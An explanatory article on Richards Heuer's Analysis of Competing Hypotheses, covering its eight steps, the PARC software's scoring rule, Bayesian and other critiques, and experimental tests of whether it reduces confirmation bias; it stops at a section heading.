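# Analysis of Competing Hypotheses: Richards Heuer's method and the tests of whether it works

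## What are the eight steps, and what is each one for?

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for comparing several explanations of the same evidence. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks in a table how well each item fits each explanation, and then tries to rule explanations out. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, devised it in the 1980s for intelligence analysts, who often have to work out what a foreign government is doing from incomplete and sometimes planted reports. He describes it in chapter 8 of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published.

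ACH is one of the "structured analytic techniques", which are step-by-step procedures that record an analyst's reasoning so that others can check it. Intelligence services in the United States and the United Kingdom made it part of their standard training before anyone had tested it much.

### Heuer and the problem he saw

Heuer studied philosophy at Williams College and joined the CIA in 1951. He spent 24 years in the Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies, and moved to the analysts' side in 1975. Jack Davis, a CIA colleague who wrote the introduction to Heuer's book, traces his interest in method partly to the case of Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB defector whom some in the agency took for a Soviet plant. Heuer retired in 1979 as head of a methodology unit and kept writing for the agency. He built ACH for a 1984 course on Soviet deception, and the whole procedure reflects the worry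 that an opponent may be faking the evidence.

Heuer designed the method to counter the way he thought most analysts work. They pick the answer that seems most likely and check whether the reports support it. If the reports do, they stop. If not, they explain the reports away or try another answer the same way. Decision analysts call this satisficing, which means taking the first answer that seems good enough without comparing all the candidates to find the best. An analyst who looks for support will nearly always find some, even for a wrong answer, because most evidence fits more than one explanation.

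Psychologists call the underlying habit confirmation bias, which means seeking, favouring or overweighting evidence for a hypothesis one already holds. Heuer describes the habit in chapter 8 without using the term. It includes at least two separate faults, since an analyst can look only for supporting evidence, or can look for all the evidence and then give the supporting evidence too much weight. A procedure might correct one fault without correcting the other.

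Heuer's remedy depends on a second idea, diagnosticity, which is how far an item of evidence helps to tell the hypotheses apart. His example is a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is sick but poor evidence about which illness the patient has, since so many illnesses cause fever. An item's diagnosticity therefore depends on which hypotheses are being compared.

Memory is also a problem, because few people can hold three, five or seven hypotheses in mind and check every report against each of them. Heuer quotes a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin advised the chemist Joseph Priestley to list the reasons for and against a decision in two columns over several days, because the reasons never all come to mind at once. ACH uses a table for the same purpose, with a column for every hypothesis.

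### Steps 1 to 4: building the matrix

In his worked example, Heuer considers whether Iraq would retaliate for a real US action against the headquarters of the Iraqi Intelligence Service in Baghdad. Les Aspin (1993) announced the action on 26 June 1993 in *Statement by Les Aspin Secretary of Defense Announcing Action Against Iraq*. Heuer invented the evidence and ratings to show the procedure, so the example doesn't show what US agencies knew or thought at the time.

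**Step 1** is to list the hypotheses. Heuer wants a group of people with different backgrounds to suggest every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges how likely it is. He cites research by Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma, who found that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. If nobody lists the correct answer, careful rating can't identify it later. Heuer sets no correct number of hypotheses, but he calls for more when uncertainty or the stakes are higher, and suggests grouping some together when there are more than about seven. The Iraq example has three: Iraq will not retaliate, Iraq will sponsor some minor terrorist actions, or Iraq is planning a major terrorist attack, perhaps on a CIA installation.

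Before the main analysis, the analyst narrows the list of hypotheses. Heuer says to reject only those that are disproved, meaning there is positive evidence against them, and to keep those that are merely unproven, meaning there is no evidence for them. Once a hypothesis is off the list, nobody looks for evidence that might support it. His standard example is deception, because an analyst should expect to see no sign of something an opponent is hiding competently. The advice is sound, but it means that a lack of evidence can hardly count against a deception hypothesis, which could stay on the list forever. Heuer therefore allows rejection after a systematic search has found nothing, though he gives no rule for how long to search.

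**Step 2** is to list the evidence, which Heuer defines very broadly. The list should include the analyst's own assumptions about what the other side wants and how it usually behaves, since these often drive the final judgment and tend to go unexamined if nobody writes them down. It should also include missing evidence. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what should be visible if it were true, and why any of it is missing. When the question is whether a neighbour will attack, the preparations its army has not made may be more informative than the ones it has.

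Pirolli, Good and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, reproduce the Iraq matrix, and its six items show how wide the category is:

- E1: Saddam Hussein's public statement that he does not intend to retaliate
- E2: the absence of a terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War
- E3: an assumption that Iraq would not want to provoke another US attack
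- E4: more frequent or longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents
- E5: an instruction to Iraqi embassies to take more security precautions
- E6: an assumption that failing to retaliate would mean an unacceptable loss of face for Saddam

Two of the six are guesses about one man's motives, and one is something that did not happen.

**Step 3** puts hypotheses across the top of a matrix and evidence down the side. In each cell the analyst enters a consistency rating, such as a plus, a minus or a letter, to record whether the item is consistent with the hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant to it. The analyst works across the rows, rating each item against every hypothesis before moving to the next. The order matters because an analyst who works down a column checks only whether the evidence fits one hypothesis, and can find plenty of support for it without noticing that the same evidence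 fits the rivals just as well. Heuer thinks Step 3 is perhaps the most important step, and the one analysts are most likely to overlook or misunderstand.

Here are three of the six rows, with Heuer's ratings:

| Evidence | H1: no retaliation | H2: minor terrorist actions | H3: major terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: Saddam says he does not intend to retaliate | + | + | + |
| E4: more or longer broadcasts to Iraqi agents | − | + | + |
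| E6: assumption that doing nothing would cost Saddam too much face | −− | + | + |

Saddam's statement (E1) has no diagnostic value. Heuer gives it no credence because Saddam might promise restraint and then strike, so it is as compatible with an attack as with none. But an analyst who already expected no retaliation and looked only at the first column would have counted it as support. The increase in radio broadcasts (E4) is diagnostic because it is more likely if Iraq is planning something than if it is not. The assumption about loss of face (E6) gets a double minus under "no retaliation", marking it as a very strong argument against that hypothesis. Heuer calls it a linchpin because it drives the conclusion towards some form of retaliation.

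But none of these three rows separates a minor action from a major attack, so the analyst needs E2 (Iraq's restraint in 1991) and E3 (its presumed wish to avoid another US strike). Both fit badly with a major attack and well enough with the other two hypotheses.

Heuer says analysts can also note how important each item is, or how easily somebody could have faked it. They can replace each plus or minus with a numerical estimate of how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true. He mentions this last option only briefly, but it changes what analysts can validly calculate from the matrix.

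**Step 4** is to revise the matrix. After seeing the ratings, the analyst may want to reword a hypothesis, add one, or merge two that no evidence can distinguish. (If the three rows above were the entire matrix, H2 and H3 should be merged into "Iraq will retaliate".) The analyst also asks whether anything outside the matrix is influencing the judgment and, if so, adds it. Items that do not discriminate between hypotheses, such as Saddam's statement, are moved to a separate list that records what the analyst considered.

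### Steps 5 to 8: reaching and reporting a judgment

In **Step 5**, the analyst now works down the columns of the matrix, one hypothesis at a time, looking for reasons to reject each. Heuer borrows this principle from the scientific method, though he admits that the whole method does not transfer to intuitive judgment. He argues that no amount of consistent evidence can prove a hypothesis, because the same evidence may fit a rival, whereas a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject one. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is therefore probably the most likely. The pluses count for far less, since anyone can make a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis.

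This is an odd way to read a table. In the preceding chapter, Heuer uses a matrix to choose a car by weighting the features, scoring each car on each feature, and buying the one with the highest total. ACH also uses a matrix, but it judges hypotheses mainly by the evidence against them. In the Iraq matrix, "no retaliation" comes out worst, and "minor terrorist actions" comes out best only because none of the six items of evidence is inconsistent with it.

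Heuer calls this ranking rough because some evidence matters more than other evidence, and a minus sign is a crude record of how badly an item fits. He also insists that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision. If analysts disagree with the result, he says, they must have left out something influential and should go back and add it. This may expose a hidden assumption, as intended, but nothing in the procedure prevents analysts from adding rows until the matrix agrees with the opinion they started with.

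**Step 6** is the main safeguard. The analyst takes the few items the conclusion depends on and asks what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading. This may mean going back to original sources, or asking what a foreign deception planner would have gained and had to give up. Heuer points out that analysts are always told to question their assumptions but not which ones, and the matrix narrows the search to those that affected the conclusion.

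Heuer promises to question several of the Iraq ratings later, but the chapter never does. The loss of face is the obvious one to question first, because it is only an assumption, and the other assumption on the list, that Iraq would not want to provoke another strike, supports "no retaliation". Giving the loss of face a double minus against "no retaliation" amounts to a belief that Saddam's pride would outweigh his caution. Without that rating, the only evidence against "no retaliation" is some radio traffic and an order to embassies to be careful, and a government that was merely afraid of being bombed again might be responsible for both.

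**Step 7** is to report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and explain why some were rejected. Policymakers may need a fallback plan in case a less likely hypothesis is true. Heuer notes that "probably true" could mean a 55 to 85 per cent chance, which leaves a 15 to 45 per cent chance that a decision rests on a mistake. He expects resistance to this step because alternatives make a report longer, many analysts feel that they weaken the argument, and a reader may seize on a rejected one as a good idea.

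**Step 8** is to name the future observations that would change the ranking of the hypotheses. Naming them in advance tells readers what to watch for and makes it harder for the analyst to explain them away if they occur.

Later summaries of ACH sometimes merge or reorder these steps; the order here is Heuer's own.

### What Heuer claimed, and on what evidence

Heuer illustrates the value of the procedure with India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which took the US government by surprise. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, said the intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer reads this as the step 1 mistake of treating an unproven hypothesis as a disproved one. He argues that analysts using ACH would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India planned to test and was hiding its preparations. They would then have had to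 ask whether India had the motive and the means to hide them, and whether US intelligence could see through the concealment. Heuer advises anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask first whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true.

The lesson is good, but the case is weak evidence for ACH because Heuer judged it in hindsight. He was writing after the tests, and the hypothesis he says analysts would "certainly" have listed is the one that had just come true. In step 1, he warns that people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities, and chapter 13 of the same book is about hindsight bias in judging intelligence work. He also doesn't ask how many false alarms the same reasoning would have raised in years when India was not about to conduct a test.

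Heuer calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and writes that it increases the odds of getting the right answer. It leaves an audit trail, so colleagues can find the exact cell they disagree about. He reports that it also tends to make analysts less sure of their favourite hypothesis and to raise their estimate of the alternatives. But he says it guarantees only "an appropriate process of analysis", not a correct answer, because the result still depends on fallible judgment and incomplete information.

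The claim about the audit trail hardly needs an experiment, because a filled-in matrix is a record, whatever its quality. The claims about accuracy and confidence do need one, and chapter 8 supplies none. Its four footnotes credit Heuer with developing the procedure, cite the Oklahoma research on generating hypotheses, give the transcript of Jeremiah's news conference, and identify the source of a closing quotation from Voltaire. Other parts of the book draw on a good deal of experimental psychology about the predictable ways unaided judgment goes wrong, but that research leaves open whether this method helps. For the effect on confidence, Heuer appeals to "common experience". He had taught the method for years, so this counts for something, but he gives no numbers or comparison group. Lower confidence is also an improvement only if the analyst was too confident to begin with, which Heuer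 partly acknowledges when he writes that the added uncertainty "may be" an accurate reflection of the situation.

### Official adoption

According to Davis's introduction to Heuer's book, the CIA was using Heuer's work in courses for all new analysts by 1999, although those who took up ACH more often used parts of it than followed all eight steps. Official support for structured techniques grew after two failures: the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken judgment in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Critics of the Iraq work complained that analysts had not tested their assumptions or seriously considered other explanations of Saddam's behaviour, which is close to Heuer's description of satisficing. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new Director of National Intelligence to make sure that agencies carried out "alternative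 analysis", but it did not prescribe ACH or any other technique. The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009 and the UK Ministry of Defence's 2013 handbook, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, both included ACH among their recommended methods.

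## How does the matrix become a score, and is the score sound?

Heuer told analysts to look at the minuses and left the arithmetic to them. In 2004 a team at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a computing laboratory in California, worked with him on a free program that does the arithmetic. *ACH0* (Good, Shrager and colleagues, 2004) explains how the program turns a finished matrix into numbers.

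### The scoring rule

An analyst using the program marks each cell as very consistent, consistent, neutral, inconsistent or very inconsistent. The analyst also gives each item of evidence a weight of high, medium or low, as a rough measure of its quality. Only the two inconsistent ratings carry a penalty:

| Weight of the item | Inconsistent | Very inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 |
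| Low | 0.5 | 1 |

A hypothesis's inconsistency score is the sum of the penalties in its column, and the hypothesis with the score nearest zero ranks first. The program shows penalties as negative numbers, but the examples below leave out the minus sign. With every item at medium weight, Heuer's Iraq matrix gives 4 for "no retaliation", 2 for a major attack and 0 for minor terrorist actions, which matches his own reading of it.

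The program also offers a "normalized" score in percentages. It starts every hypothesis at 1, multiplies by 0.85 for each penalty point, and rescales the results so that they sum to 100%. This can't change the ranking, because more penalty points always mean more multiplications by 0.85. But the percentages depend on a constant that the designers picked, which analysts can switch to 0.82 or 0.78. On the Iraq matrix, switching from 0.85 to 0.78 raises "minor terrorist actions" from 45% to 51% without any new evidence.

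Good and colleagues acknowledge that their program "does not and cannot provide detailed and accurate probabilities". They write that the plain count "tells no lies", since it is not presented as a probability. They kept the program simple because a full probabilistic model needs many numbers that analysts rarely have.

PARC's later version replaced the single weight with separate ratings for an item's credibility and relevance. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes CACHE, a web-based version PARC also built, which lets groups of analysts share evidence and matrices. Matthew Burton, a former intelligence analyst, helped write a separate open-source version.

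Heuer developed ACH further in *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), a textbook he wrote with Randolph Pherson, another former CIA officer. They presented ACH as one of about 50 techniques and made some of its steps, such as generating hypotheses and checking key assumptions, into separate techniques. They also called for hypotheses that are mutually exclusive, so that no two can both be true, and that together cover every possibility. The third edition added the Inconsistencies Finder, a simpler technique related to ACH that focuses on the evidence against each hypothesis.

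### The program against pen and paper

Pirolli and colleagues compared the program with ACH done by hand. Their participants were 25 students in an intelligence class at the Naval Postgraduate School. Twelve used the program and 13 drew their matrices with pens and rulers. Everyone worked on two cases, with 45 minutes for one and 75 for the other.

The groups did not differ significantly in how many hypotheses they listed, how much evidence they entered, or what share of their cells they marked as inconsistent (23% with the program, 25% by hand). But the program's users found the work lighter, rating their workload at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, against 5.1 for the paper group.

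With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the matrices. It also can't show whether ACH is worth using, because both groups used it and the study didn't compare the accuracy of their answers. In a companion study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, six naval reservists found the program useful but questioned its scoring and, in some cases, its result.

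### One case scored two ways

A small case makes it possible to check the scoring against probability theory. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, wrote one for an experiment on ACH, using penalties modelled on PARC's. An analyst has to decide whether a graffiti suspect is a gang member or a street artist. There are three items of evidence, and the paper fills in the matrix like this:

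| Evidence | Weight | Penalty for "gang member" | Penalty for "street artist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A background check finds the suspect is "likely" a street artist | Medium | 2.0 | 0 |
| An informant of unknown reliability says street artist | Low | 0.5 | 0 |
| A completely reliable informant says gang member | High | 0 | 4.0 |
| **Inconsistency score** | | **2.5** | **4.0** |

"Gang member" has the lower score and ranks first, although two of the three items point the other way.

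Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence. The prior, or base rate, is the probability of a hypothesis before the analyst considers the evidence at hand, and it often comes from how common such cases are. The likelihood is the probability of seeing an item of evidence if the hypothesis is true. For each hypothesis, the analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihoods of all the items, then divides by the sum of these products across the hypotheses so that the results, called posteriors, sum to 100%.

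Karvetski and Mandel treat the background check as the prior and, for illustration, take "likely" to mean 75%. They suppose that the informant of unknown reliability names the right category 55% of the time and the reliable one 95% of the time. The products are then:

- Gang member: 0.25 × 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.107
- Street artist: 0.75 × 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.021

"Gang member" therefore has a posterior of 84%, and both methods rank it first. PARC's normalized score would also rank it first, but at only 56%.

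The agreement depends on the inputs. If the "completely reliable" informant were right less than about 79% of the time, Bayes' theorem would favour "street artist", while the matrix, with the same ratings, would still favour "gang member". An analyst with such doubts would presumably lower the informant's weight. But the method doesn't tie a weight of "high" to a percentage, so it's hard to say when the analyst should lower it.

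### When the two methods must agree

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' theorem into addition, which makes it easier to compare with a count:

log posterior = log prior + sum of log likelihoods + constant

The constant is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If the priors are equal, they don't affect it either.

Adding the items' log likelihoods is valid only if the items are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that someone who knew which hypothesis was true would learn nothing about one item from seeing another.

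Now let w be the size of the penalty in a cell, with w = 0 for consistent and neutral cells, and suppose that the likelihood in each cell is e^(−w), where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of e^(−w) is −w, so the equation becomes:

log posterior = constant − inconsistency score

The hypothesis with the smallest inconsistency score then has the highest posterior, and the score gives the same ranking as Bayes' theorem, if the priors are equal, the items are independent given each hypothesis, and the penalties correspond to likelihoods in this way. A medium-weight "inconsistent" would mean a likelihood of 37%, a medium-weight "very inconsistent" 14%, and the largest penalty, 4, about 2%.

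Other bases give the same ranking, including PARC's 0.85. But 0.85 is an odd choice, because even the strongest contrary evidence the program accepts then cuts a hypothesis's score by only about half. Heuer thought a single item of evidence should sometimes settle the matter. No fixed penalty allows this, because enough small penalties against the rival hypotheses will always outweigh a single large one.

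The zeros cause more trouble, because they require all the consistent and neutral cells in a row to have the same likelihood. The count therefore assumes that an item is no more probable under a hypothesis that strongly predicts it than under one that has no bearing on it. A penalty of zero literally means a likelihood of 1, as if the hypothesis made the item certain to appear, but the shared likelihood can be lower because reducing every likelihood in a row by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

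### When they disagree

David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist and one of the method's main critics, has illustrated the problem with two imaginary hypotheses and five items of evidence. The ratings run from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent):

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
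| Hypothesis B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

ACH ranks B above A because B has the smaller score. Suppose the ratings 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 (values invented for this illustration, not taken from Mandel). With equal priors, Bayes' theorem then gives A a posterior of 71%.

The first four items are more probable under A, and together they favour it by about 7.5 to 1. The fifth favours B by 3 to 1 and is the only item that affects the count.

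Heuer discounted consistent evidence because it may fit a rival hypothesis just as well. Here it fits the rival less well, so it is diagnostic by his definition. An analyst who follows his rule for step 5 therefore discards information that Heuer said to look for in step 3.

A different prior can reverse the result again. If A's prior were only 20%, its posterior would fall to 38% and B would lead, as it does under ACH. ACH would then be right by luck, because it ranks B first whatever the prior is. An analyst can add a base rate to the matrix as a row, as the graffiti example does with the background check, but none of the eight steps explicitly requires one.

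### What the ratings mean

These calculations assume that a consistency rating stands for a likelihood. Karvetski and Mandel point out that ACH has no definition of "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third a general sense that the two go together.

The probability of an item of evidence given a hypothesis can differ from the probability of the hypothesis given that item. If Iraq were planning a major attack, it would very probably tell its embassies to take precautions, but an order to take precautions is a poor reason to expect a major attack. An analyst who rates the probability of the hypothesis given each item also includes the hypothesis's prior probability in every row, so a matrix of 20 items counts it 20 times.

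In chapter 8, Heuer gives analysts the option of filling the cells with likelihoods, which partly defines what the entries mean. The UK handbook *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts* tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. This answers the objection well, but it makes the count mostly unnecessary, because the sound way to combine likelihoods is to multiply them together with a prior, as in Bayes' theorem. Heuer does not explain how to combine the numbers.

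### Counting the same evidence twice

Both of PARC's scores treat the items as independent, but intelligence reports often aren't. Suppose that four more informants of unknown reliability call the graffiti suspect a street artist, but all are repeating what they heard from the informant already in the matrix. Each report adds 0.5 to the score for "gang member", raising it from 2.5 to 4.5. "Street artist" now ranks first, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the suspect.

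Multiplying likelihoods as if the informants were independent would also be wrong. With Bayes' theorem, the analyst can correct for this by using the probability of each report given both the hypothesis and the earlier reports. A report that only repeats an earlier one then has no effect. An ACH matrix has no place to record that one item depends on another, so the analyst has to notice the overlap and merge the rows.

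Good and colleagues warned that dependent items of evidence could make the program's guidance misleading. People don't reliably correct for this dependence on their own. Karvetski and Mandel cite one of their earlier experiments, in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency.

### Falsification and single events

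Leaving the pluses out of the score resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science. Popper argued that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes it. Mandel objects that Popper's argument applies to universal claims, whereas intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular events. "Iraq will sponsor some minor terrorist actions" is a claim about one country at one time. A single report could rarely refute it outright, because the report might be mistaken or planted.

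The objection is right about the logic. When the hypotheses cover every possibility, evidence that lowers the probability of one must raise the combined probability of the others. In the graffiti case, the reliable informant's statement counts as 4 points against "street artist", but it is equally a reason to believe "gang member".

A better argument for the rule is psychological. If confirmation bias leads analysts to overweight supporting evidence, ignoring that evidence might bring them closer to a fair reading, even though the rule is wrong as probability theory. Whether it does depends on how strong the bias is and whether analysts fill in the cells fairly, which only experiments can show.

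### Arguments that don't fit in a table

Tim van Gelder, an Australian philosopher who works on diagrams of reasoning, objects to the matrix itself. He argues that whether an item of evidence is consistent with a hypothesis usually depends on further assumptions, and the matrix has no place for the arguments for or against them. For example, any argument about whether fear alone could explain the order to Iraqi embassies appears only as a single minus sign.

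Van Gelder also complains that ACH treats the hypotheses as a flat list. In the Iraq example, the increase in radio broadcasts bears on whether Iraq will retaliate at all, not on how large the attack will be. A tree could connect the broadcasts to "Iraq will retaliate" and then split that hypothesis into minor and major attacks. With the matrix, the analyst has to rate the broadcasts separately against each size of attack.

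The PARC test somewhat supports his complaint that ACH demands too many small judgments. In the longer case, the students listed about 20 items against about four hypotheses, or some 80 ratings in 75 minutes. They marked only about a quarter of their cells as inconsistent, so roughly 60 of the 80 ratings would have added nothing to a score. An analyst still needs those ratings to see which items are diagnostic, but filling in the whole matrix is a lot of work for a small number of penalties.

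In *future trend hypothesis mapping displacing ach*, van Gelder (2008) promoted replacing ACH with hypothesis mapping, which draws the hypotheses and the arguments about them as a branching diagram. But the map of a full intelligence case can grow to hundreds of boxes, and an analyst can get as lost in it as in a large matrix. Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, keeps ACH but codes it as a set of formal arguments, so that an analyst can add a challenge to a key item and re-evaluate the whole set.

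Heuer's caution that the ranking is rough and the decision belongs to the analyst is a fair reply to anyone who treats the score as final, but a weaker defence of calculating a score at all. If the score is bad, the analyst must either accept the mistake or fall back on the unaided judgment that ACH was supposed to improve.

### Two mathematical repairs

In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (2005), Valtorta and colleagues use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows connect hypotheses, intermediate events and items of evidence, each with a table of probabilities. Analysts can link two reports to the source they share, which prevents double counting, and can specify prior probabilities separately. The networks can also represent chains of reasoning, which answers part of van Gelder's objection.

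An item that depends on three yes-or-no factors needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and an analyst may have no good basis for any of them. PARC's designers wanted to avoid this drawback.

Simon Pope and Audun Jøsang (2005) rebuilt ACH with subjective logic, a form of probability theory that represents how much an analyst doesn't know. Each opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1. An analyst with no information has an uncertainty of 1, while one with strong reports on both sides might have a belief of 0.5, a disbelief of 0.5 and no uncertainty. Both might give the hypothesis a 50% chance, but a new report should change the first analyst's estimate much more. To get a single probability, subjective logic divides the uncertainty according to a base rate, restoring the prior that ACH leaves out. The mathematics can't correct errors in the extra numbers,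 which still come from the analyst's judgment.

### Language models that fill in the matrix

*Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, an undated draft by Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, describes a system that has a language model do the rating for forecasting questions, such as whether a company's earnings will beat expectations. The model proposes warning signs that would separate the possible answers, rates how strongly each sign points towards or away from each answer, and then judges how clearly each of ten news articles shows each sign. The system gives more weight to signs that separate the answers well, adds everything up and picks the answer with the highest total. That total includes supporting evidence, which Heuer's scoring rule leaves out, and this omission is the rule's greatest weakness. The draft lists its full results as pending, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether the matrix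 improves a model's forecasts.

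## Does the method reduce confirmation bias?

Researchers testing ACH have measured confirmation bias in different ways. Some measured how strongly people still believed the hypothesis they first favoured after seeing contrary evidence. Others looked at how much weight people gave to evidence that supported their current belief, which questions they chose to ask, or whether they judged hypotheses by supporting evidence alone. These measures can give different results because a detective, for example, might ask every question that could clear a suspect but then give the answers too little weight.

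Some of these measures are better evidence of a mistake than others. Sticking with an early favourite is reasonable if the evidence still supports it. Asking a question in the hope of a supporting answer can also be reasonable, because a surprising answer may refute the hypothesis. It is harder to defend giving an item extra weight because it agrees with what one already believes. In Bayes' theorem, the likelihood of an item shouldn't depend on the prior.

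### The battleship experiment

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the most encouraging result for ACH. The same team published the experiment in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author. The participants were 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They all read about a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The cause has never been settled, and the participants considered three possible explanations: the crew rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device to kill himself and others.

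Participants read the evidence in four batches of 15 items and divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch. Twelve of them took a short ACH tutorial and used a matrix to rate every item against every explanation as they read. The other 12 just read the evidence, then filled in the same matrix at the end. The researchers held back all the contrary evidence until the third batch. By the researchers' ratings, the early batches favoured ramming and the gun captain, but friction was the best explanation overall.

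ACH made no detectable difference to how strongly participants believed the explanation they had first preferred. They gave it an average of 47 points with ACH and 51 without it, and both groups ended up giving ramming the most points. Cheikes and colleagues called this attachment to a first preference "anchoring", and used "confirmation bias" only for the weight people gave to new evidence.

To measure that weight, they correlated the points a participant had given an explanation after one batch with the support the participant saw for it in the next. A correlation of 0 would mean that earlier belief had no bearing on the later ratings. Participants almost never read evidence backwards, since only 14 of 984 ratings went against the direction the researchers had assigned. But they rated evidence for their favourite as stronger than similar evidence for a rival. The correlation was 0.28 with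 ACH and 0.36 without it, which was not a significant difference. It became significant only among people who had never worked as analysts:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No analytic experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Analytic experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

The drop from 0.77 to 0.19 is large, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. In the significance test, each person counted nine times, once for each explanation in each of three batches, as if these were separate observations. One person's nine scores are likely to resemble each other, so the result is less certain than the test suggests. The researchers also hadn't recruited people by experience, and called it fortuitous that half had been analysts.

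Another problem is that the ACH group rated each item on first reading it, while the others rated everything after reaching their final judgment, and that judgment may have influenced their ratings. Cheikes and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none, but they could check only the experienced analysts, for whom ACH had made no difference.

Even a high correlation does not prove bias. A participant who knows a lot about static electricity may find the evidence for friction convincing in every batch without letting one judgment influence the next.

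### Like-minded groups and small samples

In *The CACHE study*, Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008) tested people using CACHE, PARC's web-based version of ACH. Some worked alone, and others worked in groups of three whose members started with either different beliefs or the same belief. The researchers measured bias in the final judgment and in how people selected and rated the evidence. People working alone or in mixed groups lost much of their initial bias, while those in like-minded groups ended up more biased than they had begun.

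Every participant used ACH, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without it. The researchers also supplied a balanced stream of evidence, which should have moved people towards the middle whatever method they used. The experiment does show that people who already agreed still reinforced each other when they filled in a matrix together. That supports Heuer's advice to bring in people with different backgrounds, though his advice was about listing hypotheses rather than rating evidence.

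Kretz and Simpson, cognitive scientists at the defence company Raytheon, worked with Jacob Graham of Penn State on games in which players tried to work out who was behind a series of insurgent attacks. Some players showed anchoring and confirmation bias. Kretz, Simpson and Graham point out in *A game-based experimental protocol for identifying and overcoming judgment biases* (2012) that there was little experimental evidence that the recommended remedies improved analysis. Their own sample was too small to add much.

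The battleship experiment had only 12 people in each group, and a study that small would miss a medium-sized benefit about four times in five. Any significant difference it did find is likely to be an overestimate, because only a large difference can reach significance in such a small sample. So neither the lack of an overall effect nor the striking effect among novices is strong evidence of how well ACH works.

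### Does the order of evidence still matter?

A matrix keeps every item of evidence in view, so the order in which reports arrive should matter less. Martha Whitesmith, a British researcher on intelligence analysis, tested this in 2019 with the version of ACH that the UK intelligence community teaches. According to *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, an entry in Product on Purpose's online library of thinking methods, ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias. It also did not significantly reduce serial position effects, which occur when an item has more influence because it comes early or late in a sequence.

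Whitesmith expanded the work into a book in 2020. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, cite it for the finding that confirmation bias affects the scoring. The bias could plausibly persist despite the method in this way, because Heuer's rule is to concentrate on the minuses, and analysts assign those themselves. Someone attached to a hypothesis can mark awkward evidence as neutral and then follow every later step correctly.

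### Law students who were already fair

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues mainly measured which questions participants chose to ask. They gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and a list of 24 questions, from which the students could choose six. Some questions were likely to produce evidence of guilt, and others might clear the suspect. Before starting, one group learned about ACH and the other received general information about biases.

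Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, although the researchers had expected them to prefer incriminating ones. Both also rated the exonerating evidence as more important and thought guilt less likely after seeing the answers. ACH made no difference to how likely they thought guilt was.

Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix, and its average helpfulness rating was 57 out of 100. For most of that group, the experiment therefore tested a lesson about ACH rather than the full procedure. Maegherman and colleagues had also warned the comparison group about bias, which may have made those students more alert to it. The experiment is better evidence about whether training leads people to use the matrix. If two-thirds of law students don't use one right after learning about it, busy analysts may not either.

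Otzipka and Volbert ran a similar experiment in 2025 with 222 law students and an ambiguous murder investigation. According to Product on Purpose, the students again showed no confirmation bias, but those who used ACH were significantly more confident in their assessments of guilt.

Heuer expected the reverse. He wrote that ACH tends to make analysts less sure of their favourite hypothesis. The student result doesn't contradict him outright, because a student can be very confident in the assessment that guilt is only moderately likely. But it is still worrying, because ACH supplies no new evidence, so extra confidence is justified only if the students made better use of the evidence they had. In their later paper, Otzipka and Volbert report that ACH had not improved the students' search for evidence, their evaluation of it or their recognition of which items were diagnostic.

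### Columns, rows or plain text

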